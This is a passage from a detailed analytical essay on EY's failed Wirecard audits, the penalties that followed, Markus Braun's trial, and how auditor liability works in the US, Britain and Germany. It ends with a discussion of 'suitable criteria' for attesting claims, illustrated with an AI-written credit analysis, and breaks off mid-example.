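EY says it was the victim of an elaborate fraud (BNN Bloomberg, 2021), and some evidence supports this. In the criminal trial, the judges have shown the defendants sham contracts and forged account balances. KPMG investigated for six months and could not say whether the revenue existed, although it applied a stricter standard of proof than an ordinary audit. BaFin sided with Wirecard against its critics.

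The Wambach report also has limits. The investigators work for a competitor of EY, had one month, and already knew that Wirecard had collapsed. They treated any audit work that EY had not documented as not done. They interviewed none of the auditors and gave no verdict on any audit as a whole.

But most of their criticism concerns facts that EY had written down at the time. In March 2017 EY told Wirecard that it lacked adequate evidence, and three weeks later it signed the audit opinion based on little more than assurances from the managers it had been questioning. EY could have seen that denials from managers under suspicion proved little, even if it could not recognise a forgery.

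EY's defence is also weak on the bank balances. The trust account forgeries could deceive someone who asked the trustee or even a branch employee, but they failed in June 2020, when the banks themselves answered. EY went years without requesting crucial account information from the bank in Singapore. Markus Födisch, the presiding judge in Braun's trial, has said that the fraud would have come out more than a year earlier if EY had acted differently. EY says it deeply regrets not finding the fraud sooner.

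A later addendum by Wambach also criticised the 2018 audit. The data EY used were not detailed enough to check individual transactions, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*.

The parliamentary committee concluded that EY had seriously neglected essential procedures, and could not rule out wider weaknesses in how the firm carries out audits (European Investors gives the passage in English). It also wrote that it could not understand how EY had approved the 2016 accounts. The committee's conclusion about EY follows from the documents, although politicians have their own reasons to blame an auditor. DW's *Wirecard* (2021) reports that opposition lawmakers held the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, politically responsible for BaFin's failure.

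### Did EY give in to commercial pressure?

According to the files, EY came under several kinds of pressure. Wirecard had scheduled a press conference on its results for 6 April 2017, the day after EY signed. Ley objected when EY went to the supervisory board. EY's forensic team worked for Wirecard's management, and the company had also sought consulting from EY in India. When Ley claimed that relations between EY and Hermes's finance chief were strained, EY's auditors noted that these consulting requests suggested otherwise.

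The claim that EY signed to keep the client is only an inference. Wambach's team quotes no message in which a partner weighs the fees against the opinion, as Andersen's partners did when they discussed Enron in February 2001. The auditors may also have persuaded themselves that the partner business was real, as Bazerman and his colleagues would expect. They had accepted it for years, and doubting it in 2017 would have meant doubting their own earlier opinions. Deadline pressure could also have led them to sign, even if Wirecard's fees had been trivial. The documents are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

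The main question at Wirecard was whether the cash existed, and EY accepted poor evidence that it did. At Enron, Andersen knew most of the important facts but judged them badly. It could see that Enron's own shares backed the Raptors, so a letter from a bank would not have helped. The two kinds of failure overlap, because Enron also hid a bank's security in the Chewco deal, and EY made a judgment when it accepted a suspect's denial as sufficient. The remedies differ, though, because a direct reply from a bank can expose an invented balance, while correcting a bad accounting judgment takes someone with the knowledge and authority to overrule the partner.

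### A €500,000 fine and a two-year ban

APAS, the German audit oversight body, told prosecutors in late 2020 that it had found signs of possible crimes by EY's auditors, and the prosecutors opened an investigation. In 2023 APAS fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, which include listed companies, banks and insurers. EY could keep its existing clients. It dropped its appeal in March 2024, saying that it disagreed with some of the findings but wanted to end the proceedings.

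According to people who knew the details, APAS found that the audits were at least negligent and in some cases grossly negligent, but did not find criminal intent. EY was reportedly relieved, partly because German law then limited its liability for negligence to €4 million. APAS and EY declined to comment. Prosecutors were not bound by the regulator's view and said in April 2024 that their investigation was continuing.

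The fine was too small to matter to a firm of EY's size. The ban probably hurt more, and EY had already lost a significant share of its audits of large German companies in the years after the collapse. Both penalties came four years after EY's last clean opinion on Wirecard, too late to affect its audits of the company.

### New rules on supervision, rotation, cash and fraud

Under Germany's Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act of 2021, BaFin has examined listed companies' accounts itself since January 2022, with powers to demand information from auditors and to search premises. Previously, a private panel examined the accounts first, and BaFin could generally step in only afterwards. The change removes a delay, but it helps only if BaFin is willing to doubt a successful company, and in 2019 BaFin was unwilling to doubt Wirecard.

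The act also limits an audit firm to ten years with the same public-interest client, without the extensions that Germany used to allow, and requires lead partners to rotate after five years instead of seven. If EY's first audit covered the 2009 accounts, a ten-year limit would have made the 2018 accounts its last. A new auditor would then have looked for the cash in the same year that EY failed to find it. Partner rotation might have brought in a sceptic sooner, but new partners at the same firm inherit its earlier opinions. The act also tightened the limits on consulting for audit clients.

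The PCAOB's new confirmation standard, AS 2310, applies to audits of accounts for years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The previous American standard did not specifically require auditors to confirm cash. The new one requires them to confirm cash held by third parties or get equally direct evidence, for example by looking at the balance in the bank's own system. They must also control the confirmation process and assess whether the replies are reliable.

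AS 2310 would not have covered Wirecard, which was not listed in the United States, but it addresses the relevant problem of confirming cash held by third parties. A careless auditor might still have argued that the trustee was the third party and that its letter was enough. The standard works only if the auditor traces the cash to the institution that holds it.

ISA 240, the international standard on fraud, has also been revised for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026. It requires auditors to stay alert to signs of fraud throughout the audit and sets out more clearly what they must do when they suspect it. For listed companies, the audit report will also have to describe the most important audit matters related to fraud. Wirecard's shareholders might have learned about the Indian allegations from such a description, if EY had been willing to write it.

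In April 2017, German standards already required auditors not to rely simply on management's honesty, to consider collusion, and to be suspicious when important evidence arrived at the last minute. In Porter's terms, EY's failure was more one of deficient performance than of deficient standards. The new rules on cash close a gap in the American standards, but the new rules on fraud mostly restate in more detail a duty that EY already had.

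### The trial of Markus Braun

Braun and two former colleagues have been on trial in Munich since 8 December 2022. Prosecutors accuse them of inventing revenue for years to deceive the banks that lent to Wirecard, and put the damage at €3 billion. One of the colleagues, Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran the business in Dubai, has largely confirmed the charges and called the company's figures "synthetic fictions". The other, the former head of accounting, denies taking part.

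Braun also denies the charges. He says Marsalek, in hiding since 2020, stole real profits with Bellenhaus and others. He points out that he kept most of his fortune in Wirecard shares. The court has seen no document that proves his involvement beyond doubt, but the chat messages on his phone had disappeared by the time he handed it to prosecutors. The judges have said repeatedly that they do not believe him.

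On 3 December 2026, the 298th day of the trial, the court planned to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to finanzen.ch's *Wirecard* (2026). The verdict could still come later, and Braun intends to speak for a whole day before the judges decide.

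## Who can make an auditor pay, and whether liability improves audits

A conviction in Munich would bring Wirecard's shareholders little money. Braun and his former colleagues probably have almost nothing left, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026). Fiedler (2025) reports in *BGH* that about 50,000 shareholders have filed claims of roughly €8.5 billion against an insolvent estate of €650 million. In November 2025 the Bundesgerichtshof ranked these shareholders behind Wirecard's ordinary creditors, even if false information had led them to buy their shares. According to Haufe's *BGH zu Wirecard*, there is no prospect that anything will be left for them. EY is solvent, so it has become the investors' main target.

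Whether someone can collect damages from an auditor depends on who may sue, how badly the auditor must have behaved, who has to prove it, and how much the law lets them recover.

### Ultramares and the careless auditor

In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Co., a New York rubber importer. Touche supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1 million, but Stern was insolvent and had invented more than $700,000 in accounts receivable. A lender called Ultramares relied on one of the copies and lost money when Stern went bankrupt in January 1925.

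New York's highest court ruled in 1931 that the lender Ultramares could not sue the auditors for negligence. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo did not want to expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he let Ultramares sue for fraud, and said a jury could infer fraud if the auditors had been so careless that they had no genuine belief in their opinion.

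Many other American states go further and let a third party sue for negligence if it belongs to a limited group that the auditor knew would rely on the accounts. In 1983 New Jersey's highest court extended the right to anyone whose reliance the auditor could reasonably foresee, but the state's legislature reversed this in 1995.

The client can sue its auditor for negligence, and if the client has failed, whoever takes over its claims can sue. In 2018 a federal judge ordered PwC to pay $625 million to the US agency that insures bank deposits, which had taken over the claims of the collapsed Colonial Bank. They later settled for $335 million.

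### Two federal rules for investors

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is the strictest American rule. It covers investors who buy securities registered for public sale, if the registration documents include misstated accounts. The auditor must prove that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the accounts, and investors do not have to prove that it was careless.

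In 1968 a federal court in New York held that the accounting firm Peat Marwick had failed to prove that it had reasonably investigated BarChris, a builder of bowling alleys. The accountant who checked for important changes since the year-end had spent about 20 hours on the work and accepted management's answers without verifying them.

Damages under Section 11 cannot exceed the securities' offering price. An investor who paid $20 for a newly issued share that is worth $8 at the time of the suit can claim $12, minus any part of the fall that the auditor can show had another cause.

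Most investors buy existing shares on the stock market and have to rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which prohibits fraud in securities trading, to sue an auditor. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder*, the president of a small Chicago brokerage had persuaded customers to put money into high-yield accounts that did not exist, and he let nobody else open his mail. The customers argued that the brokerage's auditor would have uncovered the fraud if it had asked about the mail rule. In 1976 the Supreme Court decided that investors must show an intent to deceive, not just negligence. It left open whether recklessness would be enough. Federal appeals courts have since accepted recklessness, but they define it narrowly.

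The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made these suits harder by requiring investors to set out specific facts that support a strong inference of intent or recklessness before they can demand documents from the auditor. The act also changed how defendants share the damages. Suppose investors lose $500 million, the company is bankrupt, and a jury finds a reckless auditor 20% responsible. Before 1995, the investors could collect the whole $500 million from the auditor. Now the auditor owes $100 million, and normally at most $50 million more to cover what the company cannot pay. An auditor who knew of the fraud or is liable under Section 11 can still owe the full amount.

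Colleen Honigsberg, Shivaram Rajgopal and Suraj Srinivasan found in *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability* (2020) that since the act, shareholders had sued auditors less often, courts had dismissed more of the suits, and settlements had declined. They linked this partly to later Supreme Court rulings that made it even harder to sue auditors successfully.

### Caparo and the claim over NMC Health

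Caparo Industries bought shares in Fidelity, a British electrical goods company, and then took it over. Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, but Caparo said the company had lost more than £400,000. In 1990 the House of Lords ruled that Caparo could not sue the auditors for negligence. The judges reasoned that the law required an audit to help shareholders as a body supervise the directors, not to help individuals decide which shares to buy.

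After Caparo, the most serious legal threat to a British auditor is usually a claim by the company itself, brought by the liquidator or administrator who controls it once it has failed. NMC Health, a hospital operator in the United Arab Emirates and former member of London's FTSE 100 index, went into administration in April 2020 after disclosing more than $4 billion of hidden debt. Its administrators claimed about £2 billion from EY over its audits for 2012 to 2018, and the trial began in London in May 2025. They argued that EY had approved the accounts without proper access to NMC's basic accounting records. EY argued that people at NMC had colluded to deceive it.

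EY's argument raises the question of whether a company can sue its auditor over a fraud committed by the company's own managers. In 2009 the House of Lords stopped a claim against the auditors of Stone & Rolls, a company that one fraudster owned and ran. The Supreme Court later confined that ruling to its unusual facts. NMC had outside shareholders and creditors. It would make little sense to deny a company any remedy against its auditor because of the kind of fraud the auditor was supposed to look for.

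Since 2008, British companies have been able to sign agreements that limit their auditor's liability. Shareholders must approve each agreement, it can cover only one financial year, and a court can raise the limit if it is not fair and reasonable. Few listed companies appear to have signed one. Directors gain little by asking shareholders to give up a possible claim, and the SEC objects to such limits for companies that are also listed in the United States.

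### Germany's cap, before and after Wirecard

Under section 323 of the German Commercial Code, an auditor who breaches its duties is liable to the company it audited and to affiliated companies. Shareholders and lenders have no claim under this section. At the time of EY's Wirecard audits, the section capped liability for negligence, even gross negligence, at €4 million per audit of a listed company. If London's courts had applied this cap to NMC, seven negligent audits would have cost EY at most €28 million.

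The 2021 reform raised the limit for listed companies to €16 million and abolished it for gross negligence. The new limits apply to financial years beginning after 31 December 2021. Unlisted banks and insurers can recover up to €4 million for ordinary negligence and €32 million for gross negligence. Other companies can recover up to €1.5 million and €12 million respectively.

Outsiders usually have to rely on section 826 of the German Civil Code, which covers anyone who intentionally harms another person in a way that offends good morals. Courts can find intent if the auditor saw the harm as possible and accepted it, even without wanting it. Judges may infer this when an auditor was extremely and unscrupulously careless, for example by vouching for figures it never checked.

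| Rule | Who can sue | Fault required | Who must prove it | Limit on damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, New York | The client and parties in a similarly close relationship with the auditor | Negligence | Claimant | No general cap |
| US Section 11 | Buyers of registered securities | Failure to investigate reasonably | Auditor must disprove it | Offering price |
| US Rule 10b-5 | Buyers and sellers of securities | Intent or recklessness | Claimant | Usually a share of the loss, since 1995 |
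| Negligence, Britain | The company | Negligence | Claimant | None, unless shareholders agreed to one |
| German section 323 | The company and its affiliates | Negligence or intent | Company must prove the breach | €16 million for ordinary negligence at listed companies, formerly €4 million for any negligence |
| German section 826 | Anyone harmed | Intent, including acceptance of likely harm | Claimant | None |

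### Wirecard's administrator gets the files

Wirecard's insolvency administrator is seeking €1.5 billion from EY. If EY was merely negligent in its audits for 2014 to 2018, the old cap on auditor liability would limit the claim to about €20 million. To recover more, the administrator has to show intent, which requires evidence of what the auditors knew when they signed.

In December 2025 the Bundesgerichtshof made that easier. According to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*, the court treated the auditor as a kind of agent that must account to its client for its work. When Wirecard became insolvent, its right to that information passed to the administrator. EY must therefore open its files on the audits for 2016 to 2019 and on Project Ring, its investigation of the Indian purchase, and answer certain questions about the 2016 audit.

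A lower court had let EY withhold internal working papers, notes of personal impressions and confidential background material. The Bundesgerichtshof accepted that an auditor may sometimes withhold such papers, but found that EY had not given good enough reasons. These papers could be the most useful documents, because auditors are less likely to record private doubts in a polished audit file.

The court granted only part of the administrator's request. It refused him the 2014 and 2015 files because he had asked for them too late, and it refused to forbid EY from destroying documents because it saw no real danger that EY would.

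Shareholders cannot use the ruling directly, because the right to the files belonged to Wirecard. They would share in the €1.5 billion only if something remained after the estate had paid its ordinary creditors.

### Why investors can still sue EY

Investors in Germany, which has no American-style class action, can use a model case, in which a higher court answers questions common to many suits while the individual suits are on hold. In March 2022 a Munich court referred the common questions in the Wirecard suits to the Bavarian Supreme Court (BayObLG). The defendants included Braun, EY and four of its individual auditors. The court chose a bank employee from Hesse, who had lost half a million euros, as the model claimant. According to stol.it, almost 8,700 investors had sued by the end of one year and another 19,000 had registered claims.

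Germany's law on model cases, as it stood until 19 July 2024, covered claims over false public information for the capital market. In February 2025, the BayObLG ruled in *Verfahren nach dem Kapitalanleger-Musterverfahrensgesetz wegen möglicher Verletzung von fehlerhaften Kapitalmarktinformationen* (2025) that the claims against EY did not qualify. The court reasoned that Wirecard, not EY, had published the annual reports containing the audit opinions, and that EY had not taken on the task of informing the market by agreeing to audit the accounts. It made no difference whether investors accused EY of its own wrongdoing or of helping Wirecard mislead them. Fiedler reported in *Wirecard-Fall* that a law firm for investors said the ruling conflicted with earlier ones in Munich and Stuttgart.

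The model claimant and 1,076 other investors appealed, and 566 more joined them. The Bundesgerichtshof rejected all the appeals in an order, III ZB 7/25, that became widely known only in October 2026. The Bavarian legal database dates the order 26 March 2026, but the claimants' lawyers announced it on 23 October, and Glade Michel Wirtz's *Zum Anwendungsbereich des KapMuG* (2026), a law firm's briefing of 15 April, still described the model case against the auditor as pending. The court may have released the order months after deciding, or the database may be wrong.

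The order is procedural and does not decide whether EY wronged anyone. Investors can still sue EY individually, based on how it carried out the audits rather than on what Wirecard told the market. Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach's *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), a statement by the model claimant's lawyers, even welcomed the decision because the Munich courts can now resume the suits they had paused. Investors who had only registered a claim have three months to sue.

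The lawyers hope to finish in 2027, which seems optimistic. They acknowledge that, according to the Bundesgerichtshof, EY is liable to investors only for intentional and immoral harm. Each investor must also prove that the false accounts led them to invest. The lawyers call the evidence overwhelming, but they represent the claimants, and APAS reportedly found no criminal intent. The lawyers' best document is probably EY's written warning of March 2017, because it shows that, shortly before they signed, the auditors knew they lacked evidence for some revenue.

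Radomsky took a gloomier view in *Dämpfer für Wirecard-Aktionäre*, published in the Süddeutsche Zeitung. He wrote that two court decisions, made within days of each other in different cases, had greatly reduced shareholders' hopes of compensation from EY. The order on the model case was apparently one of them.

On 26 February 2026 the Bundesgerichtshof let a bank that had lent to Wirecard proceed with its own suit against EY, because the model procedure was only for investors. EY may therefore have to defend the same audits in several courts at once, and the courts could disagree.

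A new version of the law expressly treats an audit opinion as public information for the capital market. If a case like Wirecard arose now, a court could decide the common questions about the auditor once for all claimants. In the Wirecard case, the courts spent at least four years deciding which procedure to use.

### How much testing would damages pay for?

Economists expect liability to make auditors more careful because it makes them pay for losses that would otherwise fall on investors. Suppose a company's accounts have a 2% chance of containing a fraud that will cost investors €500 million if the auditor misses it. The auditor can choose how much to spend on extra tests.

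| Cost of extra tests | Chance of missing the fraud | Investors' expected loss | Cost and loss together |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 30% | €3.0 million | €3.0 million |
| €0.5 million | 20% | €2.0 million | €2.5 million |
| €0.8 million | 15% | €1.5 million | €2.3 million |
| €1.5 million | 12% | €1.2 million | €2.7 million |

Spending €0.8 million is best for everyone combined. An auditor that had to compensate investors in full whenever it missed a fraud would choose to spend that amount, because it would bear both the cost of the audit and the investors' losses.

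Now suppose the law caps damages at €4 million. Without extra tests, the auditor expects to pay 2% × 30% × €4 million = €24,000. Spending €0.8 million on the tests would halve this to €12,000, so they would cost the auditor 67 times what they saved it in damages. With a cap of €16 million, they would save €48,000, still far less than their cost. The cap would have to exceed €250 million before damages alone justified any of the tests, and €300 million before they justified spending the full €0.8 million.

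Other limits work in the same way. If the auditor owed only 20% of the loss, or investors won only one case in five, its expected payment for a missed fraud would be €100 million, and it would do no extra tests. (The example leaves out fines, lost clients and professional pride, which may matter more to an auditor than damages do.)

An auditor also cannot pay more than it has. Enron's investors recovered about $7.2 billion in settlements, most of it from banks. Andersen's American firm paid $72.5 million, about 1% of the total. In 2021 a court in Guangzhou ordered Kangmei, a Chinese drug company, to pay 52,037 investors about 2.46 billion yuan, and held its auditor and one of the auditor's partners liable for the entire sum. The audit firm could hardly have paid that much, and once damages are large enough to ruin a firm, raising them does not deter it further.

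For the same reason, the claimants' lawyers in the Wirecard case want quick judgments. They allege that EY began a "capital flight" in early 2024. This is only their allegation, but a defendant who expects to lose has a reason to move its assets out of reach.

Too much liability can also do harm, particularly if the rules are vague. Suppose an auditor pays damages only if a court finds it negligent. If the law clearly requires €0.8 million of tests, the auditor will do exactly that much. But if the law is vague, an auditor that spends €0.8 million and misses a fraud might have an even chance of losing in court, while one that spends €1.5 million is safe. The cheaper audit then costs €0.8 million plus half of €1.5 million in expected damages, or €1.55 million. The auditor will therefore spend €1.5 million, although the extra €0.7 million reduces investors' expected loss by only €0.3 million.

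Auditors can also refuse risky clients. If the chance of fraud in the example is 10% instead of 2%, an auditor who is fully liable for missing it needs at least €7.5 million on top of its normal fee. A young company that cannot pay this may not find an auditor, even if its managers are honest. Better audits might justify higher fees across the market, but not the loss of audit firms or honest companies.

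### What happened when liability changed

The 1995 reform reduced auditors' exposure to lawsuits, so researchers looked for signs that auditors had become less careful. *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (Marshall Geiger and K. Raghunandan, 2001) examined American companies that went bankrupt before and after the reform. Among companies in similar financial condition, auditors were less likely after the reform to have issued a going-concern warning in the last report before bankruptcy.

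The result fits the theory, but the reform applied to all listed companies at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. The economy was also booming in the late 1990s, which may have made auditors slow to believe that a company could fail.

A fall in warnings can also do some good, because fewer companies that survive receive one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 struggling companies will fail, and that auditors warn about 300 of the 1,000, including 60 that will fail. If fear of lawsuits leads auditors to warn about 400, including 68 that will fail, shareholders of eight more failing companies will have notice, but 92 more companies that survive will have received a warning that could frighten their lenders. Studies that include only bankrupt companies can measure the extra notice to shareholders but not the extra warnings about companies that survive.

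*Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees* (Ramgopal Venkataraman, Joseph Weber and Michael Willenborg, 2008) compares audits under the two federal rules. When a company first sells shares to the public, its auditor faces liability under Section 11, but in later years its ordinary audits mainly expose the auditor to liability under Rule 10b-5. The researchers found that accruals were lower in the audited accounts before the share sale than in those afterwards, and that auditors charged more for work that exposed them to Section 11.

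This comparison is more convincing in one respect, because managers about to sell shares have a strong reason to inflate profits, so low accruals at that point suggest somebody restrained them. But listing also changes a company, which receives a lot of cash, often grows faster and may choose different accounting policies. Underwriters and lawyers also check the offering documents, for which they too can be liable, so the auditor may not deserve all the credit.

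Researchers can also compare American states, whose rules on negligence still differ. In *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (2016), Divya Anantharaman, Jeffrey Pittman and Nader Wans found that auditors were more likely to issue going-concern warnings to struggling companies in states where they faced greater liability. The auditors all work under the same federal rules and standards, so many of the differences that spoil comparisons between countries are absent. But states differ in their industries and courts, and this study also measures caution rather than accuracy.

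British evidence suggests that some kinds of liability matter less to audit quality. Since 2001, British audit firms have been able to become limited liability partnerships, which protect partners' homes and savings if a claim over a colleague's audit bankrupts the firm. Clive Lennox and Bing Li (2012), in *The Consequences of Protecting Audit Partners' Personal Assets from the Threat of Liability*, found no evidence that audit quality fell after firms made the change. Firms could still lose all their capital, and claims large enough to reach partners' homes were rare, so partners may have given them little thought.

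Auditors seem to become more cautious when they face more liability. None of these studies shows how much liability is best, and they offer little evidence on whether liability would stop a partner who has already decided to trust management.

### Reputation where lawsuits are rare

It is hard to tell from American data whether auditors are responding to the fear of lawsuits or the fear of losing clients, because a scandal brings both. Germany and Japan offer better tests, since investors there have seldom collected much from auditors.

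ComROAD, a German maker of vehicle navigation systems, was listed on Frankfurt's market for young technology companies. It reported large sales through a nonexistent partner in Hong Kong. KPMG, which had audited the accounts, resigned in early 2002. A special audit then found that almost all of the company's revenue for 2000 was fictitious.

Joseph Weber, Michael Willenborg and Jieying Zhang found in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (2008) that the shares of KPMG's other German clients lost about 3% over the main events of the scandal, after adjusting for market movements. Companies whose investors probably depended more on a good audit lost more, and unusually many clients left KPMG that year.

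Damages were largely out of the question, so the fall is hard to attribute to investors losing a solvent auditor to sue, an explanation some economists had suggested for Andersen's clients. But technology shares were collapsing at the time, so industry news may explain part of the fall, as it may have for Andersen's clients.

ChuoAoyama was PwC's affiliate in Japan and one of the country's largest audit firms. Some of its accountants had helped Kanebo, a cosmetics and textiles company, hide large losses. In May 2006 the financial regulator ordered ChuoAoyama to stop most of its audit work for two months. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Douglas Skinner and Suraj Srinivasan, 2012) found that about a quarter of ChuoAoyama's clients left, and that larger and faster-growing companies were more likely to leave. The firm changed its name, but it closed in 2007 after another client's accounting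 scandal.

Skinner and Srinivasan see this as evidence that reputation matters even without lawsuits. It probably does, but the suspension also gave clients a practical reason to leave, because they needed another auditor while it lasted. Most of Andersen's clients had likewise waited until the firm was indicted before leaving.

The risk to EY's reputation also failed to prevent the audit failure at Wirecard. EY knew what had happened to KPMG over ComROAD and to Andersen over Enron. Germany's largest companies were free to take their audits elsewhere, and many did after the fraud came out.

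### The case for caps, and the reply

Audit firms argue that unlimited damages threaten the whole audit market. A single fraud can cause losses greater than an audit firm's assets, and commercial insurers will cover only a small part of the largest possible claims. If one of the Big Four failed, many large companies would have only three firms to choose from, and fewer after excluding any that sold them consulting services or audited a close competitor. In 2008 the European Commission used similar reasoning when it recommended that member states limit auditors' liability through a cap, a proportionate share or an agreement with the client.

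A cap on liability might also help competition. A mid-sized firm may turn down a large company that it could audit well, because losing one lawsuit would put it out of business.

There is some evidence that lawsuits can bankrupt an audit firm. Laventhol & Horwath, the seventh-largest American accounting firm, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 while facing many lawsuits over its work. But none of the largest firms has collapsed because of civil damages. Andersen collapsed after a criminal charge, and PwC paid $335 million over Colonial Bank without any obvious threat to its survival. Claimants usually settle for what a firm can pay, since bankrupting it would leave them with less.

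The stronger reply is that the usual caps are far below the losses they are supposed to prevent. In the example above, a €16 million cap gave the auditor almost no reason to do tests that would have been worth many times their cost to investors. A cap of ten times a €5 million audit fee would also have been too low. A cap of several hundred million euros would keep most of the deterrent and still rule out a claim for billions, but insurers might not cover it, and smaller firms could not pay it.

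Proportionate liability, which limits the auditor to paying its own share of the loss, addresses a different complaint, that the auditor ends up paying for the people who committed the fraud. That seems fair to the auditor, but if the company is bankrupt, investors bear the rest of the loss, even though they were less able than the auditor to discover the fraud.

Germany's new rule is a reasonable compromise for listed companies. It limits what an auditor owes for an ordinary mistake to an amount the auditor can insure, but sets no limit for an auditor that ignores obvious warnings. Its effect will depend largely on how courts define gross negligence, since claims above €16 million now require it. The rule still gives shareholders no claim of their own, so they would have to prove intent, as Wirecard's shareholders must.

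## What can be attested at all: the requirement of suitable criteria

A court can hold an auditor liable for approving false accounts only if someone can say what correct accounts would have shown. Accounting rules make this possible. If a company buys a machine for $10 million and expects to use it for ten years, under the usual rules it reports the machine at cost minus depreciation, or $7 million after three years. Without such a rule, an auditor could not call any of the figures wrong if one company reported the original $10 million, another the $4 million it could get by selling the machine, and a third the $12 million that a replacement would cost.

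Accountants measure a subject against benchmarks they call "criteria". In an audit, the accounting rules are the criteria, and the auditor refers to them only in the words "in conformity with". Auditors had little reason to think about criteria in general until clients asked them to vouch for things that accounting rules did not cover.

### From accounts to other subjects

The AICPA issued the first American attestation standards in 1986. By then, clients were asking accountants to report on computer software, investment performance and compliance with contracts. The standards applied to attestation engagements in general, in which an independent practitioner reports on a subject measured against stated criteria.

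Practitioners also began to report on companies' internal controls. For that work, the PCAOB's *AT Section 501* requires management to evaluate the controls against suitable "control criteria". The general American standard of 2001, which the PCAOB keeps as *AT Section 101*, lists subjects as varied as the floor area of a building, the price of a basket of goods on a certain date, a company's compliance with the law, and a break-even analysis. An analysis written by an AI system could also fit this list.

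The Center for Audit Quality (2022) told the PCAOB in a comment letter that its member firms were receiving more requests for such reports. Sustainability is now one of the main subjects of these reports. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026), 73% of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information in 2023 obtained outside assurance on at least part of it.

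Someone must take responsibility for the subject before a practitioner can attest to it. The PCAOB defines this party as one or more people, who may represent an organisation, and does not let them base their claims solely on the practitioner's work. An AI system cannot take responsibility in this sense, so the bank or research firm that uses its analysis would have to. That organisation would also need its own grounds for believing the analysis. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the main international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information, states that a practitioner's report is no substitute for such grounds.

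### The tests for suitable criteria

The IAASB has five tests for suitable criteria, and the AICPA's standard, AT-C 105, has four. The Journal of Accountancy (2016) notes that the AICPA based AT-C 105 on the IAASB's ISAE 3000, but the AICPA kept the four tests from its own earlier standard.

| What suitable criteria must do | ISAE 3000 | AT-C 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Bear on the subject and help users decide | Relevance | Relevance |
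| Leave out nothing that could change users' decisions | Completeness | Completeness |
| Let different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results | Reliability | Measurability |
| Be free from bias | Neutrality | Objectivity |
| Produce information that users can understand | Understandability | No separate test |

Consistency is often the hardest test to pass. The PCAOB wants criteria precise enough that competent people using them will ordinarily obtain "materially similar measurements". These people need not always reach the same conclusion, and a forecast allows a wider range of reasonable answers than the past return on an investment. But a practitioner must not attest to a claim like "we are an ethical company" unless the company can say how it measures ethics in a way others could apply consistently. The example comes from *Introduction to Sustainability Examination and Review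 Engagements* (AICPA, 2018), a chapter of a guide for practitioners.

ICAEW, an English accountants' institute, suggests that practitioners test a vague law or regulation by asking whether two materially different presentations of the same facts could both be "properly prepared" under it. If they could, management has to write down in more detail how it applied the rule, and the practitioner uses both the rule and the explanation as criteria.

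A subject can have more than one set of suitable criteria. A company that wants to show its customers are satisfied could count the complaints it resolved to the customer's satisfaction, or the new customers who bought again within three months. Suppose it resolved 95 of 100 complaints, but only 20% of new customers did buy again in that time. A practitioner could attest to either figure, and the company would presumably choose the complaint figure.

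Criteria that are too vague for reasonable assurance are also too vague for limited assurance, because doing less work does not make them more precise.

### Who chooses the criteria, and who must see them

The client or the party responsible for the subject normally chooses the criteria, and the practitioner decides whether they are suitable. Practitioners can usually presume that criteria are suitable if the law prescribes them or an expert body developed them through an open process, such as public consultation. They have to look more closely at criteria from a trade group, a software vendor or the client.

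The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the people who will rely on the report helped to choose the criteria. It also prefers that those users, or the client, acknowledge that specially written criteria suit the users' needs, but does not require this. Such criteria are unsuitable if they would produce a misleading report.

Users must also be able to see the criteria. The client can publish them or print them with its claim, or the practitioner can include them in the report. Nobody has to explain criteria that everyone understands, such as measuring distance in feet. If only some people have access to the criteria, such as the parties to a private contract that contains them, the PCAOB requires the practitioner to restrict the report to those people. A company that keeps its method of scoring AI-produced analyses secret therefore could not give the general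 public an attestation of the scores.

A practitioner who finds the criteria unsuitable before accepting the work must raise the problem with the client. If the client cannot fix it, the IAASB's ISAE 3000 forbids the practitioner to accept the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it, and even then the practitioner may not claim to have followed the standard. A practitioner who discovers the problem later must consider withdrawing, or else give a qualified or adverse conclusion or a disclaimer. The American standard of 2001 was similar, and the Journal of Accountancy advised practitioners to decline such work, though these rules depend on practitioners being willing to turn down a fee.

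### Five claims about an AI-produced credit analysis

Suppose a bank is considering a $50 million loan to a manufacturer. An AI system reads the company's filings and press coverage, writes a 12-page credit analysis, and recommends the loan. The bank's lending committee wants an independent practitioner to attest to five claims about the analysis.

| Claim | Main problem | A version that a practitioner could attest |
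|---|---|---|
| Its figures match the cited filings | More than one version of a filing may exist | Each cited figure equals the one for the same item and period in the latest version filed by a stated date, after rounding |
| Its ratios recompute | The formulas may be missing or chosen to flatter | Each ratio follows from the cited figures and the formulas in the bank's lending manual |
| Its sources are complete | Nobody can list everything relevant | The system retrieved every document on a stated list and every result of a stated search |
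| Its reasoning is sound | Competent analysts would disagree | The cited passages support the factual statements, and the analysis discusses every risk listed in the manual |
| Its recommendation is right | "Right" has no agreed meaning | The recommendation follows from the bank's written lending rules |

The claim about figures needs the least revision. If the company first reported revenue of $812 million and later corrected it to $790 million, both figures match a filing, so the criteria must specify which version counts. They must also cover figures that have no citation. The rewritten claim gives no assurance that the filing itself is correct, so an analysis that repeated Enron's overstated profits would have passed.

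Ratios are easy to recompute but also easy to choose selectively. Suppose the manufacturer has borrowed $240 million, owes $60 million on leases, and holds $40 million in cash. Its EBITDA is $80 million after $16 million of one-off costs. An analyst could calculate its debt relative to EBITDA in at least three ways:

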